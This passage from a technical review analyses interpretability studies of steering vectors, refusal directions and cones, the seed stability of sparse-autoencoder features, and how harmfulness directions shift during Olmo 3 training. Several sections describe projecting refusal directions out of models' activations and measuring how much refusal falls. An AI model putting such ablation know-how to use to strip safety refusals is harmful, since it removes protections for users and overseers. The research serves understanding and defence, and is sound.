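| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
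| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

These results are weak evidence. In the first experiment, the random vector added to v had length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. The addition turned v by 45° if v also had length 1, but by only 6° if v had length 10, so similar text would be unsurprising in that case.

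A separate test used random vectors as long as v. Adding one on top of v moved the next-token scores a further 54% to 105% of the distance that v alone had moved them. A vector mostly in the null space should have moved them very little. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the random vector to v changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are unrelated and equally large, the total change is √2 times as large as either one, which gives a ratio of 0.71 even with no null space. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. For Llama, where v had more effect than the random vectors, the same calculation predicts 0.48 to 0.65, and the observed values were 0.47 to 0.68.

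Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that random changes to the scores are incoherent and average out over a text. They may well be right, but that would mean the two vectors match on one trait and still produce different outputs.

A small d also does not establish equivalence, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a margin fixed in advance. With 100 independent texts per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so a 90% interval extends 0.23 to either side, and even an estimate of zero would not establish equivalence within 0.2. Using the same prompts in both conditions narrows the interval if the scores are correlated. The results make large differences unlikely in this experiment. However, in a further test on prompts like those used for extraction, d between v and v plus a random vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath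 attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but for a given difference in means, more variance makes d smaller.

The comparison with principal components has another problem, because their sign is arbitrary and the paper does not say how it was chosen. The cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54. Reversing a steering vector also roughly reverses its effect. If the signs were left as the software returned them and the components had strong effects, the two vectors should have had opposite effects in about five of the ten comparisons, with a large d, but this happened in none of them. Either Venkatesh and Kurapath fixed the signs without mentioning it, or the components hardly changed the traits, in which case the small values of d mean that the mean differences hardly changed them either.

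A comparison with unsteered text would settle this, since two vectors that do nothing would also pass the test. The paper plots scores for v from zero strength upwards, but doesn't report an effect size relative to unsteered text for either kind of vector. Some of the angle between the two may be sampling error, as most of Braun's datasets needed about twice as many pairs to reach a cosine of 0.9. The algebra does not depend on these experiments, but they provide little evidence of how far it applies to real models.

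### Different vectors, similar circuits

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors. One was a difference of means. They trained the other two, one to make desired replies more probable and one to favour desired replies over undesired ones. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B answered 99% and 100% of harmless prompts. With any of the three vectors, both models answered at most 3%. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

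They then looked for the circuit behind each vector, meaning a small set of connections between the model's components that accounts for most of the steering effect. They estimated each connection's contribution, kept the steered values on the most important connections and restored the unsteered values on all others. The share of the effect that survives is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

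Here m is the score of the token that the steered model prefers minus the score of the token that the unsteered model prefers. It is measured with steering acting through the circuit C, through all connections M, or through none. For the difference-of-means direction, about a tenth of the connections gave a faithfulness of 0.85.

The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, as a share of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%. This is good evidence that the three vectors work through largely the same components. It doesn't show that the circuit is specific to refusal. A circuit for another behaviour would have been a better baseline for that than random connections. The methods were also not fully independent, since some of the training text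 for the two learned vectors came from the model steered with the mean difference.

Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the vectors' coordinates to zero and kept most of the effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. However, they selected coordinates by the average gradient of m, which depends mainly on the model. If the later layers were linear, this gradient would be the same for every vector on the same text, and even unrelated vectors would yield the same selection. The overlap therefore reflects which coordinates the later layers respond to more than what the three methods found. The reduced vectors still work, which fits the null-space argument that much of a vector can vary without changing its effect.

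The match is also limited to one layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning performed similarly whichever layer they were added at. But in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the changes they produced at the final layer formed two clusters, one for vectors added at layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. Steering at the last layer produced a change with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Similar performance at two layers is therefore poor evidence that the vectors work by the same mechanism.

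### Directions for different kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses one method to extract 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, whereas Cheng and colleagues used different methods on the same concept. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these 11 directions range from −0.06 to 0.92, and most are far too low for sampling error to explain. The directions form two groups, one for refusals based on safety or content policy and one for refusals because the model lacks the necessary information or ability.

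Steering with any of these directions gives a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, but their effects differ at the same strength. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Using different strengths can bring the results closer together. The direction for requests that treat the model as human, at strength 60, and the one for help with crimes, at strength 30, both made Gemma refuse 66% of harmless prompts and nearly all harmful ones. One exception to the similar trade-off was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates at about the unsteered level of 50%.

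Two directions can have the same effect on whether a model refuses but different effects on the reasons it gives. A language model classified the reasons given in 25 responses per direction. With the direction for unsupported requests, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of them treated the request as unclear, and with the direction for unqualified professional advice, all cited safety or ethics.

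After the researchers projected a single safety direction out of Gemma's activations, the model still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in the four categories concerning missing information or abilities, but at most 15% in any other category. The effect also varies with the prompts used to compute the direction. In Qwen-7B, the researchers computed directions from five draws of 33 prompts, three from each of the 11 categories. Projecting these directions out changed between 17% and 64% of refusals, depending on the draw.

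The paper attributes the similar steering effects to a core of SAE features shared by all 11 kinds. For each kind, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose firing rates rose most from answered harmless prompts to refused ones, and nearly 900 features appeared on every list. This overlap probably overstates the shared core. Few of an SAE's 16,384 features fire at any one token, so each list may have been filled out with many features whose firing rates did not differ at all, taken in the same arbitrary order each time. An SAE trained from another seed might also split the core into different features.

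### Refusal as a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had already proposed replacing the single direction with a cone. They searched by gradient descent for directions with a chosen effect on refusal, instead of averaging activations. A cone with perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ as its edges contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

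They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and checked 256 random directions from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

Some of this would happen even if a model had only one refusal direction. Adding r raises a refusal score with gradient g whenever g·r is positive, and if that holds for every edge of a cone, it holds for every direction inside the cone. Projecting out r is a stricter test. If harmful and harmless activations differ only along a unit vector u, and the refusal score depends only on the component along u, projecting out a unit vector r removes a fraction (r·u)² of the difference in score. For perpendicular directions these fractions add up to at most 1, so five of them remove at most a fifth each on average. A single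 direction could therefore produce a cone whose effect weakens as its dimension grows, so finding such a cone does not by itself rule out a single refusal direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues' test of independence is more informative. They first found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Projecting out either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because those layers mix directions. They therefore called two directions "representationally independent" if projecting out one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. By penalizing such changes during training, they found several nearly independent directions, each of which affected refusal clearly more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined effect grew as more of these directions were used together. This is evidence that refusal depends on more than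 one direction. It does not establish that the directions correspond to separate mechanisms, because all the searches used the same target replies, which were generated by steering with the difference of means.

### What follows from the same behaviour

If two vectors change a behaviour by the same amount, one can replace the other for that behaviour, on similar prompts and at the strengths tested. Showing this requires a clear effect compared with no steering, strengths at which the model does not already refuse everything, and a check for side effects. In Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments, projecting out the difference-of-means direction lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while projecting out their optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9.

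Averages can also hide differences between prompts, because g changes with the prompt. In one test, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found that geometry did not predict these differences. Across pairs of inputs, the similarity of their difference vectors had a correlation of only −0.03 with the gap between the steering strengths at which the target concept first appeared.

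If two methods have found the same direction, the cosine between their vectors should be about as high as sampling error allows. Cheng and colleagues report cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, which are well above chance but far below the 0.96 or more between vectors from repeated samples of one kind of refusal. Showing that two directions share a mechanism requires causal evidence, such as Cheng and colleagues' exchange of circuits.

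Adding a vector to a model's activations shows only that later layers respond to it, not that the model itself uses that direction. In the toy model, later layers respond to t even though the activations never vary along t. To show that a model uses a direction, one must also show that its activations normally differ along it and that removing this difference changes the model's behaviour.

A direction can still be reproducible. For a given model, layer, token position and population of prompts, there is exactly one difference of means, and more examples give a more precise estimate of it. For a given prompt and a small change in the refusal score, exactly one shortest vector produces that change, and it is parallel to g. Either vector could reasonably be called "the refusal direction", but they may point in different directions. A researcher who follows the difference of means through fine-tuning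 is tracking only one vector that affects refusal, and others may change differently.

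## Which sparse autoencoder features return when the seed changes

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. Anyone who finds a refusal feature in one SAE and steers with its decoder vector needs to know whether that feature would also appear in a second training run.

### Matching features between two SAEs

Reordering an SAE's features leaves its reconstruction unchanged, so feature 500 in one SAE has no special relation to feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore match features before comparing SAEs, usually by the cosine similarity between the features' decoder vectors.

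One-to-one assignment pairs each feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first SAE with the most similar feature in the second, even if several features share the same match. Suppose the first SAE has three features for names of months, each with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the only month feature in the second. All three count as returning under nearest-neighbour matching, but only one does under one-to-one assignment.

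Most studies count a feature as returning if its cosine with the closest feature from the other seed is at least 0.7. Chance alone hardly ever produces such a match, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given direction. The criterion is still loose, because 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46°. By comparison, refusal directions computed from different small samples of prompts had a cosine of about 0.92 with each other.

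Two features with the same decoder vector can still activate on different inputs, because the encoder vector determines when each is active, so some studies require both vectors to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also filters out features whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, most of which collapsed during training.

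### Why reported agreement ranges from 30% to 80%

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different seeds on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features one-to-one between the SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this test. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

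The cosines fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of features with no real counterpart. Adding seeds revealed counterparts for more features, but only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Agreement between seeds fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similar features in two of those SAEs, for instance at neighbouring layers, may therefore be partly due to their shared starting weights.

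Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported an agreement of 0.80 and argued that consistent features are achievable. Their figure is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one assignment, not the share of features above a threshold. An average of 0.69, for example, could mean that 60% of features return with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have partners at 0.3, or that every feature has a partner at 0.69. The share of features above a threshold of 0.9 would be 60% in the first case and zero in the second.

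The difference in measures probably explains only part of the gap. Of Song and colleagues' 16,383 feature pairs, 13,640 have a cosine above 0.58. Given the average of 0.80, between about half and 83% of the features would pass a threshold of 0.7. Even the low end of that range is above 42%, although both studies used Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues used SAEs with half as many features, trained them on the residual stream, and selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE.

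Features with a higher cosine also seem to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model explain both features in a pair and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Common features also matched better than rare ones, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for those active less than about twice per million tokens.

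The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the same data perfectly with at most k active features per activation, and in each dictionary different sets of k coefficients always produce different activations. With enough suitable data, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. But the theorem uses k·C(F, k)² activations, where F is the dictionary size and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from it. For F = 16,384 and k = 64, this is about 10³⁶³. Real SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption of perfect reconstruction.

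Dictionaries from two runs can differ even when both are close to correct. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and SAEs with 160 learned features, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.95 between the true features and the learned features matched to them, but only 0.77 between two runs. The spare capacity let each run represent the same feature in several acceptable ways.

### 96 SAEs that differ only in their starting weights

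Two runs are too few to distinguish a feature that always returns from one that returns half the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues therefore trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used TopK, which kept only the 64 most active features for each token. They trained all 96 on the same billion tokens in the same order.

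For each feature i in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If the count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ/95

A feature counts as stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and as unstable if p̂ᵢ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in four or fewer. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching produced almost the same sets of matched features, with 98% of their combined members appearing in both.

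The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so one would expect to find about 75% of the features again in a single new SAE. This is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. Many features return in nearly every run, but a smaller group return in almost none.

The next table compares this split across SAE types, with the model, layer and dictionary size fixed. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The ReLU SAE is the original design, with an L1 penalty on feature activations. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

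| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
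| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Better reconstruction generally goes with less stability, but the tradeoff varies. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features as TopK, though it keeps a few more features active. Small differences in the table mean little, because elsewhere in the paper Gerasimov and colleagues report different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for what appear to be the same TopK settings as in the fourth row.

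Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average cosine similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives inactive features.

The proportion of unstable features varies widely between models and layers. In GPT-2 it falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It is 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B and 47% for an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Quadrupling the dictionary size at layer 4 of GPT-2 reduced the proportion from 22% to 9%, so larger dictionaries are not always less stable.

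Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. The number of active features (k) may matter more than the amount of data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128. At k = 256, the share stayed near zero regardless of the number of training tokens.

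### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting them to zero. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they compared removing N stable features with removing 4N unstable ones. They measured the loss of explained variance, then put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. By both measures, removing stable features did much more damage. The unstable features removed had been active more often in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, compared with 0.44%), so their rarity does not explain why removing them did less damage.

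This is good evidence about ordinary web text but weaker evidence about a particular safety-relevant feature. A feature that is active only on requests for help with a crime would barely affect the average prediction loss, whether or not it was stable.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples that activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Typical unstable features respond to words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", and typical stable ones to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable or unstable from its explanation alone with 88% accuracy.

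A convincing explanation is poor evidence that a feature will return when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted the feature's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the matched feature in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10 to it. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still had high explanation scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply at a wide range of cosine thresholds.

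### Do unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the unstable features in different SAEs are often different bases for the same subspace. After finding signs of this in GPT-2, they built a synthetic model to test whether the mechanism is enough to make features unstable. It has 32-dimensional activations and 100 true features, which are the rows of

W = [D; UV]

Each synthetic activation is the sum of eight of 100 features. Eighty of these features are the rows of D and point in unrelated directions. The other 20 are the rows of UV, the rank-2 block, and lie in one plane because each is a combination of the same two rows of V. In TopK sparse autoencoders trained from several seeds, the first 80 features returned almost every time, while the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

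SAE features from two seeds can span the same plane even when no individual feature returns. Each feature can only add a positive multiple of its decoder vector. Three decoder vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any vector in a plane, using at most two at a time. Three at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same. Every vector in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature returns, but the subspace overlap is 1.

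This resembles principal components with nearly equal eigenvalues, where the span is stable but the individual vectors are not. Unlike principal components, SAE features have no eigenvalues to show which of them belong together. PCA on fixed data also returns the same components every time unless two eigenvalues are exactly equal, whereas SAEs trained on identical data still differ because their loss has many local minima.

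In the synthetic model, the data contain information about the 20 true features, whereas a covariance matrix with two equal eigenvalues contains no information about which axes are the right ones. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations in which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the rest of the reconstruction, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's decoder vectors were. The method requires knowing how many true features there are, so it helps diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it.

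Even here, rotation within the plane may be only part of the explanation. Four vectors spaced evenly around a plane come within 45° of every direction in it, so if 20 learned vectors were spread around the plane, nearly all would have a match at a cosine of 0.7. The reappearance probability is only 0.25, which suggests that many of the learned vectors also point partly out of the plane. In line with this, Gerasimov and colleagues describe the overlap between seeds as clearly above the random level, not as complete.

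For GPT-2, they measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies. Put a group's decoder vectors into a matrix with singular values σₖ, and let qₖ be σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ qₖ ln qₖ)

which equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. As a share of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, it was 0.59 to 0.65 for unstable features and 0.80 to 0.81 for an equal number of stable ones. Equal numbers matter because the effective rank depends on the size of the group. Even 768 completely random directions would have an effective rank of about 0.81 of the dimension, not 1.

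The unstable features therefore do occupy fewer dimensions, but they still take up 450 to 500 of the 768, a much larger share than the plane in the synthetic model, which had 2 dimensions out of 32.

To test whether this subspace returns, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r leading singular directions of the unstable features in one SAE, with projection matrix Pₐ. They then calculated how much of the unstable features in another SAE, the columns of Xₛ, lies within them:

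‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The result was close to the one obtained when both sets of features came from the same SAE. But a random subspace with r dimensions would already capture r/768 on average, which is 59% for r = 451. The paper shows a random baseline for the synthetic model and reports none for GPT-2.

The test is much more informative when r is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the singular values fall exponentially, with an effective rank of 0.59. The first 77 directions would then capture 58% of the features they came from, compared with 10% for a random subspace. If the figure for another SAE's unstable features were also close to 58%, chance could not explain it. The claim may well hold up under this comparison, but every figure should appear with its random-subspace baseline, r/768.

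The comparison also needs a baseline besides a random subspace. All these SAEs learned from the same activations, so their decoder vectors may favour some directions whether or not the features are stable. A stricter test would be whether one SAE's unstable features capture another SAE's unstable features better than an equal number of stable features do.

Gerasimov and colleagues come closer to this with a linear classifier that separates unstable decoder vectors from all the others. A classifier trained on one SAE worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.18. The result shows that unstable features tend to lie in the same region in every SAE, but not that they fill a common subspace. A linear classifier detects only a tendency to point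 in a similar direction, which vectors spread evenly around a subspace don't have.

### Concepts with several valid bases

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) gives a reason why SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different but equally valid features. Many concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and their activations lie on a curve or surface, which the paper calls a manifold. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a ring. An SAE can represent a ring with a few features that together span the plane containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In both cases, several choices of vectors work equally well.

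Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two solutions. The SAEs needed many more features to reconstruct a manifold than the number of dimensions it occupies. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation of seed dependence, but they do not compare seeds in their main experiments.

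Their work also suggests that decoder cosines are a poor guide to which features belong together, because features that cover different parts of one manifold can have unrelated decoder vectors. For colours, days and temperatures, the groups were clear from which features were active together, but not from decoder cosines. To check whether a ring of weekdays has returned in a second SAE, one would therefore find the group in each SAE from which features are active together, then compare the spans of the two groups.

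### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce this instability is to use a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, although it explains less variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving low-variance directions more weight in the TopK loss, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder vectors can point. Each must be a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction:

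D = WC + Λ

The rows of C are 32,000 cluster centres of the activations, each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is the correction, whose length is limited. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%).

Two details make the improvement hard to interpret. First, the archetypal decoder vectors share a common direction much more strongly. One direction contains 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, and this raises their cosines with any partner. Matching the dictionary against random weighted averages of the same cluster centres would show how much of the 0.93 this explains. Second, the published code initialises W as an identity matrix, so each decoder vector starts at a cluster centre. If the runs used the same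 centres, they also started with the same decoder, so changing the seed made less difference to the setup.

The method has not yet carried over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE so that, for every n, its first n features alone reconstruct the activation as well as possible. This gives the features a fixed order. In a synthetic test, the average cosine similarity between seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2 2B, only the early features became more reproducible than in a comparable design that orders features in a few large blocks. Average agreement over all 4,096 features was lower than in that design, and reconstruction was slightly worse. One-to-one matching ignores order, so ordering the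 features raises the score only if the features themselves change less between seeds.

Pooling keeps the usual training method and selects features afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two standard benchmarks (0.673 against 0.656 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.850 against 0.818 for explanation scores) and slightly worse on two others. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, but the method still takes several times as much compute as training one SAE. Some features also became less reproducible during the brief training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with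 reconstruction.

If the aim is only to know which features to trust, a single run may be enough. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicts a feature's stability from six statistics of one run, with an AUC of 0.87. A classifier fitted to one seed's dictionary worked almost as well on another's.

### SAEs whose features are subspaces

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces single decoder vectors with groups of vectors. In its GPT-2 experiments, an SAE has 4,096 groups of six vectors and keeps the 20 most active groups for each token. The ring formed by the model's representations of the months can then occupy one group instead of being split among many features.

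They show that an L1 penalty encourages such splitting. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and the SAE already has decoder vectors along both axes. To reconstruct the vector (1, 1)/√2, it needs a coefficient of 0.71 on each axis, so the penalty applies to a total of 1.41. With an extra decoder vector along the diagonal, it needs a single coefficient of 1. The extra vector therefore lowers the loss, even though the axes already span the plane. This argument does not cover TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs can split concepts this way and still look more stable, because when decoder vectors are densely packed, each one is likely to have a neighbour in the other SAE that is close enough to pass a threshold of 0.7.

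Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under the following assumptions, every best solution of their method uses a single group of vectors, whose reconstructions span exactly the concept's subspace. The activations must contain only one concept, without noise, and be spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension m. The groups must contain at least m vectors, only one group may be active at a time, and the weight of the penalty on each group's rank must be positive and below t²/m.

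A second theorem uses the Davis–Kahan bound to say how many activations are needed to estimate this subspace from their second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix without subtracting the mean). Because the activations are uniform on the sphere, that matrix has m eigenvalues equal to t²/m, and the others are zero. The eigengap is therefore t²/m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point on the sphere is within ε of the estimated subspace if the number of activations n satisfies

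n ≥ 128 m² ln(2d/δ) t²/ε²

For m = 6, d = 768, an error of a tenth of the radius and δ = 0.05, this is about 4.8 million activations. Under the same assumptions, however, six random activations are enough, because without noise they all lie exactly in the subspace and span it with no error. A gap condition is needed only when noise or other concepts are present. The gap then depends on the concept's weakest direction, along which the activations' variance may be far smaller than t²/m.

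In GPT-2, the groups represented families of related concepts better. A classifier using one group's six numbers identified which member of a family was present (which weekday, for example) with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for a classifier using up to six features of the best ordinary SAE. But the groups' reconstructions were somewhat worse, preserving 98.7% of the model's next-token performance instead of 99.6%, and their explanation scores were lower.

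Individual vectors within a group can still differ between seeds, because rotating the group's six coordinates, and its decoder vectors to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor which groups are active. Comparisons across seeds should therefore measure the overlap between the subspaces the groups span. Dalili and Mahdavi trained with three seeds in GPT-2, but in their main results they average performance over the seeds and do not test whether the same groups return.

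## How far directions move during training and fine-tuning

Further training changes the language model itself, unlike redrawing prompts or changing an SAE's seed. To measure how far a direction moves, researchers run the same prompts through checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), recompute the direction for each one at the same layer with the same method, and take the cosine between the results. With identical prompts, an unchanged model would give a cosine of 1, so a lower value reflects training rather than sampling error.

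### Three changes behind one cosine

Suppose there are several kinds of harmful prompt. Let μᵢ be the mean activation for kind i and μ₀ the mean for harmless prompts, so that the direction for kind i is vᵢ = μᵢ − μ₀. Training may add the same vector to every activation, which moves every class mean but doesn't change the directions. It may also rotate the whole space, which turns the directions but preserves the angles between them. Or it may shift only the activations for kind i by some vector uᵢ, which changes vᵢ to vᵢ + uᵢ and doesn't change the other directions.

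| Change | Class mean against its old position | Direction against its old version | Angles among directions at one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift of all activations | moves | unchanged | unchanged |
| Common rotation | moves | turns | unchanged |
| Change to one concept | moves for that concept | turns for that concept | change for pairs that include it |

The cosine between an old and a new direction cannot distinguish a rotation common to all directions from a change to the concept. Telling them apart requires comparing the angles between several directions. If many directions turn but keep their mutual angles, a common rotation is the natural explanation. Changed angles are less conclusive because they may also have a common cause, such as a linear map that stretches the space.

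### Harmfulness directions over the training of Olmo 3

In work they describe as exploratory, Maruyama and Pace followed such a set of directions through nearly the whole training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. Of their 39 checkpoints, 35 come from the three stages of pretraining. The other four are the finished base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example replies), the model after DPO (training on pairs of better and worse replies), and the final Instruct model. For seven categories of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations, they took the difference of means between 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. They used layer 15 throughout because a general harmfulness direction worked best there in the Instruct model.

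The cosines between checkpoints form three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining and the base model, and the three chat versions, whose directions are very close together. Similarity falls much more steeply between blocks than within them. Uneven spacing between checkpoints could create such boundaries artificially, but the boundaries within pretraining fall inside evenly spaced runs of checkpoints. The largest single turn comes between the base model and SFT, and the directions hardly move after that. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate the base model from SFT, so they can't rule out that a long gap explains the size of the turn.

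The pattern is nearly identical for all seven categories, and Maruyama and Pace conclude that global changes cause it, rather than anything the model learns about a particular harm. Two further measurements support this conclusion. The mean activation for harmless prompts moved along with the harmful means, mostly at the same few checkpoints. The angles among the seven directions changed a great deal between the start of training and step 100,000 but remained fairly stable afterwards, including through SFT. Judging by the last column of the table, most of the later turning therefore looks like a common rotation, though not all of it, since the privacy and hate-speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harmfulness direction at SFT. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single map between checkpoints could account for most of the change.

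The near-identical patterns are less telling than they seem, because the seven directions have much in common by construction. All the harmful prompts come from one dataset (BeaverTails) and all the harmless ones from another (Alpaca), so every direction contains the difference in wording and form between the two. Write each direction as vᵢ = s + pᵢ, where s is the shared part, pᵢ is the category's own part, and all these parts are perpendicular. Let f be the share of s in the squared length. If the parts keep their lengths and stay perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the old and new directions is

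f·cos(s, s′) + (1 − f)·cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)

When f = 0.8, completely replacing a category's own part changes this cosine by only 0.2. Seven heat maps would therefore look similar even if some categories had changed much more than others.

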